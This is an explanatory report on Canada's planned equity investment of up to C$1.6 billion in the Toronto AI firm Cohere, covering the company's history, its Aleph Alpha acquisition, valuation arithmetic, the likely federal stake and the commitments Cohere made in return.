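# Canada's investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere

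## Cohere and the road to a federal stake

On October 29, 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government of Canada would buy shares worth up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for businesses and governments. The purchase would make the government a part owner whose shares gain or lose value with the company, unlike a grant, which is not repaid, or a loan, which is repaid with interest. Scott (2026) wrote in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* that it was likely the largest equity investment the federal government had ever made in a single private technology company.

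Over the last two of Cohere's seven years in business, the federal government went from helping to pay for the company's computers to wanting to own part of it.

### What Cohere sells, and to whom

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. All three had studied computer science in the city, according to the University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni* (2026). The company also has roots in Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Gomez co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's large language models, according to Goldman's *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (2026).

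A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To train one, developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and have it make these predictions on enormous quantities of writing. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers so that later predictions will be slightly better. The transformer made this practical at great scale because it processes the words of a training passage in parallel, calculating how much each one bears on the others, whereas earlier designs processed them one at a time. Further training then enables the model to follow instructions, such as a request to summarise a contract.

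Cohere's models of this kind are called Command. Command A came out in March 2025, and Cohere claimed that it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tasks while answering 75% faster, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia backs $500M funding round for Cohere at $6.8B valuation* (2025). GPT-4o had been released ten months earlier.

Most customers need more than a model, because the answers they want are in their own files. Suppose an insurance clerk asks which policies exclude flood damage. Cohere's Embed software converts documents into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and uses them to find candidates. Another tool, Rerank, sorts these by relevance, and Command writes an answer from the best of them. North, which Cohere called its flagship when it raised money in August 2025, combines these tools and adds agents. These are programs in which the model carries out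 a series of steps, such as opening a file, querying a database and filling in a form. Cohere also makes versions for particular industries. One is "North for Pharma", where it plans to add technology from Reliant AI, a company whose purchase the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) described in May.

The more unusual part of the offer is that customers can run the models themselves. An ordinary chatbot sends a user's question to a data centre that the developer controls or rents. Cohere sells access that way too, but a customer can instead run the models in a sealed-off part of a commercial cloud or on machines in its own building. Cohere was already advertising both options when it announced a US$270 million funding round in 2023. Command A runs on two graphics processors, the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic, so a bank or a ministry could afford the hardware. Gomez has said that Cohere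 can neither see the data passing through models installed this way nor switch those models off, according to *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026), an admiring profile by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit.

In the same profile, Frosst explained Cohere's choice of customers. A language model is only as useful as the data it can reach, and rules restrict where banks, telephone companies and power utilities can send their most important data. A supplier willing to run its model where the data is kept can therefore sell to customers that a chatbot company cannot. Frosst also said that Cohere had spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors. Its customers want expenses filed and contracts summarised, which doesn't require a model that can do abstract mathematics. Frosst's slogan is "not AGI but ROI", meaning return on investment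 rather than artificial general intelligence, the broadly human-level system that OpenAI and others are pursuing.

These reasons come from a seller, and there is also a less flattering explanation. Goldman wrote in April 2026 that Cohere had struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had spent billions on researchers, chips and data centres. A company that cannot outspend such rivals has a strong incentive to pick a market where model size matters less. Both explanations are probably true.

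Cohere's customers and partners include the Canadian telephone company Bell, the bank RBC, Germany's SAP and Japan's Fujitsu, which built a Japanese-language model on Cohere's platform. According to Gomez, about 80% of revenue came from the United States in 2025, but by early 2026 that share had fallen below half while the business more than doubled. The shift helps to explain why Cohere now sells its products as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or an organisation can run under its own control. Some buyers outside the United States would rather not depend on an American supplier.

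### Growth, and the purchase of Aleph Alpha

Private investors paid for most of this by buying new shares in a series of funding rounds, each at an agreed value for the whole company. Komo, a data aggregator, lists US$40 million in 2021 and US$125 million in 2022, before the US$270 million of 2023. Cohere then raised US$500 million in July 2024 at a valuation of US$5.5 billion and another US$500 million in August 2025 at US$6.8 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cohere raises $500 million in new funding*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reports that six weeks later the Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus Capital Management committed a further US$100 million, which brought the valuation to about US$7 billion.

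The Business Development Bank and PSP Investments, which manages the pensions of federal employees, are both Crown corporations, companies that the Canadian state owns but that operate at some distance from ministers. PSP took part in the August 2025 round as an existing investor. Public bodies therefore had money in Cohere well before Carney's announcement. The October 2026 purchase was larger, and this time a prime minister presented it as national policy.

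Sales lagged behind the company's early forecasts and then picked up. By the middle of 2025, Cohere's sales were reportedly running at US$100 million a year. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*, citing The Information, reported that this was US$350 million less than Cohere had told investors in 2023 to expect by then. By the end of 2025, its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts then in force, had reportedly reached US$240 million, beating its target for the year.

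On April 24, 2026, Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha announced a plan to combine. Aleph Alpha, also founded in 2019, began as one of the few European developers of large language models but had since turned to helping businesses and governments use AI, according to Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* (2026). Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had stepped down as chief executive some months earlier. Through the deal, Cohere was gaining staff, German customers and government connections more than a rival model.

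Schwarz Group, the retail conglomerate behind the Lidl supermarkets and a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, backed the plan with a commitment of €500 million, or about US$600 million. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) describes the money as "structured financing", a loose term that can cover loans, shares or a mixture. Schwarz also agreed to lead Cohere's next round of share sales, the Series E. Six months later, the Canadian government announced its own investment alongside that same round.

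The companies described the deal as a merger, but Cohere is in substance buying Aleph Alpha, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*. The announced terms fit that description. The combined company keeps Cohere's name and chief executive, and Aleph Alpha's shareholders are to receive Cohere shares, according to a CNBC report cited by The Decoder. The Financial Times put the combined company's value at around US$20 billion.

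The purchase has been slow. Gomez did not announce that the two companies had agreed terms until September 16, 2026, on stage at ALL IN, an annual AI conference in Montreal. Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that regulators still had to approve the deal and that the companies expected to complete it before the end of the year. On October 29 Cohere was still "in the final steps" of the purchase, McLauchlan (2026) wrote in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*. No closing seems to have been announced by early December.

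Completion would take Cohere from a little over 500 employees to more than 1,000. It also raises the question of where the company will be based. BetaKit's April report described a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany, while Riehl's September report described two headquarters, in Toronto and Berlin. The difference may be only in wording, but it matters to a government that wants a Canadian company in return for its money. A Canadian head office is among the promises Cohere made in October.

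### From paying for computers to buying shares

Cohere's first federal money was for computing power. In its 2024 budget, Justin Trudeau's government set aside C$2 billion over five years for a Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy ("compute" means the chips and data centres that run AI). Ministers published the strategy on December 5, 2024, and reserved up to C$700 million of the funding for private data-centre projects. The next day Chrystia Freeland, the finance minister, awarded Cohere up to C$240 million, more than a third of that sum (Department of Finance Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024).

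The federal money was meant to help Cohere raise private capital, which would give its partners a reason to build a multibillion-dollar data centre in Canada that Cohere and other Canadian firms could use. Freeland spoke of the need to "crowd in" private money, according to the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024). On March 20, 2025, within a week of Carney taking office, the new industry minister, Anita Anand, finalised the award as a contribution to a C$725 million Cohere project, according to the Government of Canada (2025). The federal share was about a third of the project's cost. Ministers called the award an investment in both announcements, but neither announcement mentions shares. They described the return as computing capacity on Canadian soil, along with the jobs and industry that might grow up around it.

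By that summer the government was also thinking of Cohere as a supplier. On August 19, 2025, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, and Joël Lightbound, the minister in charge of procurement, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company to explore uses of its software in the public service (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). The memorandum did not commit the government to buy anything, but Cohere tried to turn it into business, and within a month it was hiring engineers and lobbying officials in Ottawa (The Logic, 2025).

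In late September 2025, the same week that the Business Development Bank invested, Industry Minister Mélanie Joly closed the ALL IN conference with a promise that commentators have quoted ever since: "We will build Cohere and we will make it a Canadian champion." According to Soltys (2025), she explained that Canada needed economic growth and that AI was all about growth. Soltys rightly found this much more pointed than the usual praise for a local success. A national champion is a firm that a state deliberately helps to grow so that it can compete worldwide. When a government helps pay for a data centre that several companies may use, it leaves the market to pick the winner, at least in principle. Joly had named the company she wanted to win, though she had not yet said how the government would help it.

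On February 14, 2026, Solomon and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI in Munich and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan ten weeks later, and Solomon called it "a big moment for Canadian AI". BetaKit's profile of the company described the deal as having the direct support of both governments, though the timing alone does not prove that they arranged it.

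The new national AI strategy, which was out by early June 2026, provided the means for a federal stake. According to Scott's summary, the government confirmed that it planned to take stakes in the most promising Canadian AI firms to help them grow, and a separate C$500 million fund was to serve a similar purpose. Cohere was the obvious candidate, and in a June 4 interview for BNN Bloomberg's *Market Outlook* (2026), the host was already asking where the company fitted into the plan. By September, The Globe and Mail was reporting talks in which Cohere hoped to raise between US$2 billion and US$3 billion from the Canadian government and the company's existing backers.

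### The announcement at Mila

Carney announced the news at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, alongside Gomez and Solomon. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, is a core member of the institute, and Mila (2026) had said in May that it was planning joint research with the company on how well AI handles the French language and culture of Quebec.

It was also the first day of a summit between Canada and the European Union. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* that Carney was welcoming European leaders to the city to forge closer ties. McLauchlan described the summit as part of an effort to build an alliance of middle powers that would depend less on the United States. Cohere suited the occasion because it was a Canadian AI company in the process of buying a German one. Earlier that day, Carney had released Canada's first national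 security strategy in two decades.

The government committed to buying up to C$1.6 billion of shares, in stages and on what Carney called a "commercial basis", alongside private investors that include Nvidia, Bell and Schwarz Group. The private investors are buying into Cohere's Series E, in which the company is seeking C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, according to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026). In return for the federal investment, Cohere promised to keep its head office in Canada and to add technical jobs and computing there. Three days later, the headline of a BNN Bloomberg article, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026), treated the purchase as done. The official announcement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) published as *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, was more careful. It described a "commitment"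 to a "planned" investment, which leaves open how much of Cohere, if any, the government owned when the article appeared.

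## What a C$35.7 billion valuation means

The government's investment of up to C$1.6 billion would buy a stake in Cohere whose size depends on the company's valuation. Cohere put that valuation at C$35.7 billion when it announced its Series E, a figure that includes money it was still trying to raise.

### How a private company gets a price

Cohere's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares. Anyone can look up the latest share price of a company on the stock market, but Cohere's shares do not trade on an exchange, so they get a new price only when investors buy some. Usually one investor, the lead, negotiates that price and the rest accept it.

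A valuation can exclude or include the new shares sold in a funding round. Suppose a company has 80 shares and investors agree to pay C$1 million for each new one. Its pre-money valuation, the value before the round, is C$80 million. Selling 20 new shares brings in C$20 million, so its post-money valuation is C$100 million. An investor who bought all 20 would own 20% of the company. Dividing C$20 million by the pre-money valuation would wrongly give 25%.

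Cohere's numbers fit together in the same way. Dina (2026), in *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E*, cited a Bloomberg valuation of US$20.5 billion that excludes the new money. Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, also described that figure as pre-money, according to 杨 (2026), in *Cohere正在推进一轮大规模融资，估值超200亿美元*. To compare it with Cohere's own figure, one needs an exchange rate. Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, converted the federal C$1.6 billion to about US$1.14 billion, which implies roughly C$1.40 to US$1. The rest is addition:

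- US$20.5 billion × 1.40 = C$28.7 billion before the round
- C$28.7 billion + C$7 billion of new money = C$35.7 billion after it

The match is exact, so C$35.7 billion is almost certainly a post-money valuation that assumes Cohere raises the full C$7 billion. Sacra's *Cohere*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, rightly calls the valuation "prospective". Each dollar the round falls short lowers the post-money valuation by a dollar.

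Cohere's valuation has nearly tripled since last year, from US$7 billion (about C$9.8 billion) to C$28.7 billion just before the new money arrives. This is the fairest comparison, because the C$35.7 billion figure includes the new cash. Setting C$35.7 billion beside last year's US$7 billion would suggest a fivefold increase, but that also mixes two currencies. The rise is still much faster than in the year to August 2025, when the valuation grew by only about a quarter.

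The C$35.7 billion valuation is the price investors have agreed to pay for each new Cohere share, multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. The new shares would make up about a fifth of the company. Nobody has offered C$35.7 billion for all of it, and an owner who tried to sell all the shares at once might get more or much less.

### A first close, and who is in it

Large rounds often close in steps. At the initial close, the first investors sign and the company can start using their money, while the round stays open to others. Cohere (2026) announced its initial close on October 29, in a press release with "targeting" in the headline. The company would not tell Bloomberg how much of the C$7 billion it had secured, though Chadwick said the initial close included "most of it".

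Some news coverage presented the funding round as complete. The headline of Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* treats the whole sum as raised, though the summary below it correctly describes an initial close. In Germany, the news agency dpa reported that Cohere had completed the round, and Ostfriesen-Zeitung ran the story as *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* ("Schwarz Group invests billions in AI start-up Cohere"). The agency's financial service soon replaced "billions" with "big", explaining that nobody had disclosed how much each investor was contributing. The corrected story, which BÖRSE ONLINE published, still called the round complete.

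Cohere had completed only the first step, so its claim to the largest private financing in Canadian technology depends, for now, on a target and an undisclosed sum.

The only published figure for Schwarz's contribution is the US$600 million (€500 million) it promised in April, far less than "billions". Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported that the money would go into this round. dpa converted the C$7 billion target to €4.7 billion, so Schwarz's known contribution is a little over a tenth of the total. Schwarz may have raised its commitment since April, but Bloomberg was still using the US$600 million figure in October. The German headline most likely attributed the size of the whole round to its lead investor.

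As far as anyone knows, Schwarz, the lead investor, has promised US$600 million, or C$840 million at C$1.40 to US$1. That is about half as much as the Canadian government might pay. Together the two sums make C$2.44 billion, or 35% of the target.

The other investors have not disclosed how much they invested. Two are new to Cohere: Bell Ventures, the investment arm of the telephone company, and Bullhound Capital, a European technology investor. Three already owned shares: the chip designer Nvidia, the Montreal venture capital firm Inovia Capital, and Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco.

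Chadwick's remark gives a rough lower limit for this group's commitments. "Most" of C$7 billion is more than C$3.5 billion. Even if that includes all the federal money and all of Schwarz's US$600 million, the five others must have promised over C$1 billion between them, unless Schwarz is contributing more than it has disclosed.

### How much of Cohere the government would own

If the round fills and the government invests the full C$1.6 billion, its share would be about 4.5% (C$1.6 billion divided by C$35.7 billion). No official percentage is public. This estimate assumes that the government pays the same price per share as other investors, including for any shares it buys in later stages.

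A smaller funding round would leave the government with a slightly larger share of Cohere, because other investors would hold fewer new shares. A smaller federal payment would have a much stronger effect, reducing the government's share.

| Total raised | Federal money paid | Value after the round | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C$7 billion | C$1.6 billion | C$35.7 billion | 4.5% |
| C$5 billion | C$1.6 billion | C$33.7 billion | 4.7% |
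| C$3.5 billion | C$1.6 billion | C$32.2 billion | 5.0% |
| C$7 billion | C$0.8 billion | C$35.7 billion | 2.2% |

The C$3.5 billion row shows the smallest round compatible with Chadwick's "most of it". A fully paid federal stake should therefore be between 4.5% and 5% when the round ends, which is too little to control the company by votes alone.

The percentage could shrink afterwards if Cohere issues new shares, because each existing share would then be a smaller fraction of the company. This is called dilution. The purchase of Aleph Alpha could cause it, since Aleph Alpha's owners are to receive Cohere shares. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that they would get around 10% of the combined company, according to Mukherjee and Ersen.

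Those shares would dilute the government's stake only if the US$20.5 billion doesn't already include them, and it probably does. SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026) described the Series E as a round for the combined company. In April, Handelsblatt reported a valuation near US$20 billion alongside the split in ownership, according to Particle News' *cohere to merge with germanys aleph alpha*, so that figure also seems to cover both companies. If the October price covers Cohere alone, the purchase would reduce the federal share from 4.5% to about 4%.

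Cohere has signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE, a cybersecurity company, and paying in shares would dilute existing shareholders a little more. Issuing new shares to employees or in another funding round would also dilute them. Dilution wouldn't necessarily reduce the value of the government's stake, since 4% of a more valuable company can be worth more than 4.5% was before.

The type of share may matter more than the percentage. Venture investors usually get preferred shares. If the company is sold or shuts down, these entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Nobody has said publicly whether the government's shares carry that right.

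Cohere could raise its C$7 billion, do badly, and sell itself for C$9.8 billion, its value in 2025. With ordinary shares, the government's 4.5% would then bring in about C$440 million, a loss of nearly C$1.2 billion. If all the investors had a standard right to repayment instead, the government would get its C$1.6 billion back, as long as the company had few debts. Cohere had raised about US$1.6 billion before this round, according to SiliconANGLE, or some C$2.2 billion. With the new C$7 billion, the investors' claims would come to C$9.2 billion, which the sale would cover.

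This protection usually ends when a company goes public, because its preferred shares then convert into common shares. Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports that some industry observers see the Series E as preparation for a listing. A listing would also give the government a daily market price for its stake and, in time, a way to sell it.

### What investors are paying for each dollar of sales

Cohere's annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, according to Dina. The company didn't disclose the amount, so any estimate of it has to start from an older figure.

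Sacra estimates that recurring revenue had reached US$240 million by the end of 2025. September's level was presumably lower, since sales were growing fast. Multiplying US$240 million by 2.65 therefore gives a ceiling for September 2026 of about US$640 million. Dividing the price by that amount gives the lowest plausible multiple:

- US$20.5 billion ÷ US$0.64 billion = 32

A more realistic starting point comes from an earlier estimate, Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR*. That amount lies between the US$100 million a year that the press reported for the middle of 2025 and the US$240 million at the end of it, so it is a reasonable stand-in for September:

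- US$150 million × 2.65 = about US$400 million
- US$20.5 billion ÷ US$0.4 billion = about 51

Investors are thus valuing Cohere at about 50 times its recurring revenue. The multiple would be 64 at the post-money valuation of about US$25.5 billion, but that includes US$5 billion of the investors' own cash, so the pre-money figure is a better guide to what they think the business is worth.

Fifty times annual sales is a high multiple by almost any standard. A company with 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, which would be respectable for a software firm, would need 250 years at its present size to earn back that price. Investors in a company like Cohere expect it to grow, so whether the price is fair depends on that growth.

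### The case that the price is fair

Cohere's valuation has risen roughly in line with its revenue. Over about a year, the valuation rose from US$7 billion to US$20.5 billion, a factor of 2.9, while recurring revenue grew by a factor of 2.65. Investors are therefore paying about 10% more for each dollar of recurring revenue than they did in September 2025. This percentage can be calculated without knowing the starting revenue, which cancels out when the two years' valuation-to-revenue multiples are compared.

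Aleph Alpha may account for even that 10%. If its owners' shares make up a tenth of the US$20.5 billion valuation, Cohere alone is worth about US$18.5 billion. That is 2.6 times its 2025 valuation, and its sales grew by nearly the same factor.

Cohere also beat its internal target for recurring revenue in 2025, which was US$200 million according to Sacra. Sacra adds that large customers have signed multi-year contracts, which makes future income easier to predict. Cohere's customers include RBC, TD Bank, the accounting firm PwC and the German submarine maker TKMS. Organisations like these take a long time to choose a supplier and tend to stay with it once they have connected its software to their own files.

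Private investors are also joining the round, which is some evidence that ministers did not make up the price.

### The case that it is high

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of the private investors have reasons to want Cohere to grow even if its shares do poorly. Schwarz is building a cloud business, STACKIT, and the head of Schwarz's technology division told dpa that the company aims to build Cohere's models into it. Bell is a Cohere customer, and Nvidia sells the chips on which AI developers spend much of their money. Inovia and Prosperity7 are closer to ordinary financial investors, but both already owned shares, and a high price for new shares raises the value they can report for their existing ones. Among the named private investors, Bullhound is the only newcomer whose main business is investing. A large investment from Bullhound would be better evidence for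 the price than Schwarz's commitment, but nobody has published how much it invested.

This year's multiple is in line with last year's, but last year's price may also have been too high. Investors in 2025 paid about 47 times recurring revenue, based on the same US$150 million estimate, for a company that had recently fallen far short of its own forecasts.

Cohere's valuation can also be compared with OpenAI's in early 2024, when a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at US$80 billion or more. OpenAI's recurring revenue had reached US$2 billion at the end of 2023, ten times the level of a year earlier, according to Sacra, so the valuation was at least 40 times revenue. Cohere's multiple is probably higher, although its sales have been growing much more slowly than OpenAI's were then. This suggests that investors are paying a great deal for Cohere's growth, but it doesn't establish a fair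 price in late 2026, because investors' appetite for AI shares has changed since 2024.

The customer figures raise a different doubt. Cohere says it has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, which implies it had only about 15 in the autumn of 2025. Revenue grew by a factor of 2.65 over the same period. If both figures are right, the average customer now pays about 87% less than before, a drop from US$10 million a year to about US$1.3 million on the estimates above.

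Customer numbers can grow faster than sales for innocent reasons. New customers often start with a small trial and expand it later, and Sacra attributes the past year's growth partly to existing customers who bought more after Cohere launched North. Cohere may also have changed what it counts as a customer, since 15 seems low for a firm that already worked with so many large businesses. In either case, the twentyfold increase in customers is a poor measure of sales growth, and the 165% growth rate is more reliable.

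Growth has also slowed. Sacra estimates that recurring revenue rose by 287% during 2025, from US$62 million to US$240 million, compared with more than 165% in the year to September 2026. Some slowing is normal as a company gets larger, but at a valuation of 50 times revenue, how quickly growth slows makes a big difference to the investors.

Ten times recurring revenue would still be a generous valuation for an established software company. If investors eventually valued Cohere at that multiple, and it had spent the new cash, it would need about US$2.55 billion of recurring revenue to be worth the US$25.5 billion post-money price. That is more than six times its estimated recurring revenue in September 2026. Cohere would reach it in just under two years if sales kept growing by 165% a year, or in about four and a half years at 50%. The investors would then only have broken even, and any further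 dilution would delay that.

Costs also matter, but Cohere does not have to publish accounts, and no figure for its profit or loss seems to be public. Its founders have long presented low spending on training as an advantage. The Series E suggests that spending will rise, since the round is meant to bring in about three times as much as Cohere had previously raised in total. Sacra notes that part of the money is for long-term computing infrastructure for training models, and Gomez told dpa that the company intends to compete at the technological frontier. Cohere's better-funded rivals have already shown how expensive that is. If Cohere follows them, it will earn less profit on each dollar of sales than the frugal company its founders describe would have, and a valuation of 50 times revenue will be harder to justify.

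## What the government is buying, and what Cohere promised

The Canadian government is buying Cohere shares at about 50 times sales and, like an investment fund, hopes to sell them for more later. It also wants engineers, computers and a head office in Canada. Shares alone would not secure any of these, so the October announcement paired the purchase with a list of commitments from Cohere. The value of those commitments depends on an agreement whose terms have not been published.

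### Shares, grants, loans and contracts

A government can support a company by giving it money, lending it money, buying its products or buying its shares. With a grant, the company's owners keep any gain. A lender earns only interest, however valuable the company becomes. With a purchase contract, the government gets software, and its main risk is that the supplier disappears and a ministry has to start again with another. A shareholder can lose everything it invested, because a failed company pays its creditors first, but it also gets a proportional share of any gain.

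The table shows what C$100 million would bring back by each route, ignoring dilution and any special rights that come with the shares.

| Form of support | Company triples in value | Company loses half its value | Company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Repayable loan | C$100 million plus interest | C$100 million plus interest | Whatever the company's assets can cover |
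| Purchase contract | The software | The software | Software delivered before the failure |
| Ordinary shares | C$300 million | C$50 million | Usually nothing |

Shares suit a young company because they require no repayments, although issuing them dilutes the existing owners' stakes. Interest on a C$1.6 billion loan at 5% would cost Cohere C$80 million a year, about a seventh of its estimated recurring revenue in September.

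The C$240 million that Cohere received for computing in 2025 was a contribution, the Canadian term for a transfer that the recipient must spend on an agreed purpose and account for. *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's entry in the government's public register, lists the agreement's value, its dates (March 10, 2025 to April 30, 2049) and the result officials expected.

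The change from a contribution to shares makes the government less dependent on Cohere's promises. When a government gives money away, the recipient's promises are all it gets in return, so it has a strong reason to write them into the agreement. If it buys shares at a fair price, the shares are worth what it paid for them that day, and any jobs or data centres are extra.

Cohere's reason for promising anything is less obvious. In an April speech about ports and other major projects, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) defended loans and grants by arguing that such projects benefit the economy beyond their private returns. Shares in Cohere would pay the government only the private return. The government is using the commitments to try to get the wider benefits too, but a company that can raise the same money elsewhere without promising Canadian jobs has little reason to agree to them.

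Cohere may not have been able to raise the last C$1.6 billion easily at this price. Or it may have promised roughly what it already planned to do, or thought that having a government as an owner would impress other governments. Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of Parliament, asked what gap Ottawa was trying to fill when Canada has large pension funds and many technology investors (McIntyre, 2026, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*). The answer affects how much the commitments add. If Cohere was going to hire those engineers in Canada anyway, the government is getting little beyond the shares.

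### "Up to" and "in stages"

The C$1.6 billion is a ceiling, and the government has announced no minimum. It plans to pay in stages, but the official release does not give their number, dates or sizes.

McIntyre still called the investment "planned" on November 2, a day after the BNN Bloomberg headline said taxpayers already owned part of Cohere. But Cohere announced its initial close on the day of Carney's speech, so the government may have signed something, or even paid a first instalment, without announcing it. The government's last award to Cohere took about three and a half months from announcement to final agreement. A similar delay would put the final agreement this time in mid-February 2027.

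The federal government already had a stake in Cohere before the headline appeared, because its Business Development Bank owned shares. *Cohere raises another US$100M as BDC joins backers* (Hemmadi, 2025) also listed Export Development Canada, a federal Crown corporation that finances exporters, among the company's existing backers.

Paying in stages can limit the government's loss if Cohere runs into trouble early and the agreement allows the government to stop paying. But the size of its stake then depends on the price of the later shares. Suppose the government pays half the money now and half in two years, and Cohere's share price doubles in between. If the agreement fixes today's price for both halves, the government gets roughly 4.5%, the same as if it paid everything now. If it has to pay the new price, its second C$800 million buys half as many shares, and its total stake is about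 3.4%.

If Cohere's value fell, a fixed price would make the government overpay for the second half. Taxpayers would do best with a fixed price and a right to refuse, but a company with other investors to choose from would probably want something in exchange for that right.

### The Crown corporation that negotiated the deal

McIntyre reported that the Canada Development Investment Corporation (CDEV) negotiated for the government. CDEV is a Crown corporation that has managed, and sometimes sold, federal holdings in companies since 1982. It has its own board and answers to Parliament through the minister of finance.

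There are good reasons to use such a body. The Financial Administration Act, which sets the rules for federal money, forbids anyone from acquiring shares on the Crown's behalf unless an Act of Parliament authorizes it. A department therefore cannot buy shares in a company as easily as it can buy software, but a corporation that exists to hold investments has wider powers. Its staff can also negotiate share terms, vote at meetings and decide when to sell, over a period in which the minister may change several times. If a minister wanted Cohere to open an office in a particular constituency, CDEV's managers would be better placed than a civil servant to refuse to pass on the request.

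That independence is limited, because the government owns all of CDEV, controls appointments to its board and can issue it a formal directive. Joly had named Cohere as a future champion a year before the Prime Minister announced the investment, so CDEV's managers probably didn't pick the company purely on its financial merits. They may still have negotiated hard over the terms. It is not yet clear whether CDEV will hold the shares itself or has only arranged their purchase.

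### How the purchase enters the federal accounts

Buying C$1.6 billion of shares normally adds nothing to the federal deficit on the day of the purchase, because the government exchanges cash for an asset of equal value. A grant of the same size would add the full amount. *The Liberals are spending Canada’s energy windfall* (Smith, 2026) reports that the November 5 budget projects a deficit of C$62.3 billion. The government will therefore in effect borrow the money for the shares, and the interest does count as spending. At an illustrative rate of 3.5%, the interest would be C$56 million a year.

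The government would record any losses later. If it holds the shares directly, it would normally keep them on its books at the purchase price until their value fell in a way that looked lasting, and then record the fall as an expense. If CDEV holds them, it would generally revalue them each year, and the changes would reach the federal accounts through CDEV's results. If the government held ordinary shares, a sale of Cohere at its 2025 value could cost it nearly C$1.2 billion. That loss might damage a budget that a different government has to present.

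When a government knowingly pays more for shares than they are worth, however, the excess is a grant and should be added to the deficit immediately. Carney's description of the purchase as "commercial" therefore matters for the accounts as well as the political argument.

Buying shares was convenient for the government because a share purchase is not operating spending. Department of Finance Canada's *Cover letter by Prime Minister and Finance Minister* (2026) promises to balance the operating budget next year, one year ahead of schedule, and the purchase does not affect that promise. Public ownership also fits the broader theme of Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), which has a section headed "Giving Canadians a stake in what we build" within a part on making the economy stronger and more sovereign.

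Accounting probably mattered less than ministers' wish for the public to share in any profit, which they have stated repeatedly. The government could have absorbed a grant of the full C$1.6 billion, which equals about 2.6% of the projected deficit. Smith reported that it had found an extra C$21.5 billion in revenue and savings since the spring, mostly because of higher oil prices.

### What Cohere promised

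The official release from the Prime Minister of Canada lists five commitments, of which only the first two have a number and a date.

| Commitment | Amount | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New high-paying technical jobs in Canada | At least 1,000 | 2030 |
| Additional computing infrastructure in Canada | At least C$1.7 billion | 2030 |
| Canadian incorporation and headquarters | Not applicable | None given |
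| Research partnerships in Canada, and openings for students and recent graduates | None given | None given |
| Continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | None given | None given |

The jobs target is ambitious. Cohere had a little over 500 employees before the Aleph Alpha purchase, so 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada alone would roughly triple its size. But its recurring revenue is growing by 165% a year, so it may need that many people anyway. The published wording also leaves open whether job losses are subtracted from the total. If Cohere hires 1,000 engineers and dismisses 400, it could count either 1,000 new jobs or 600.

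The C$1.7 billion for computing is slightly more than the government's maximum investment of C$1.6 billion, and about a quarter of what Cohere hopes to raise in the round. At roughly US$40 million per megawatt of AI data centre, chips included, it would buy about 30 megawatts. The November budget proposes financial backing for 500 megawatts of computing in Canada, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). If Cohere rents space in a data centre that the government also supports, some of the computing it has promised could depend on a second source of public money.

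Cohere is to "commit" C$1.7 billion by 2030, which may not mean spending it by then. For example, it could meet the target by signing a ten-year lease in 2029, even if most of the payments, and perhaps some of the machines, came later.

The remaining promises are vaguer. Cohere has agreed to "keep working" with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body founded in 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI, but this commits it to nothing new. The release also doesn't specify how many students Cohere should take on or how much it should spend on research partnerships.

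Within days, MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026) reported larger numbers. Trinh described the C$4 billion as planned spending on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, and reported it separately from the 1,000 jobs that Cohere linked to the federal money.

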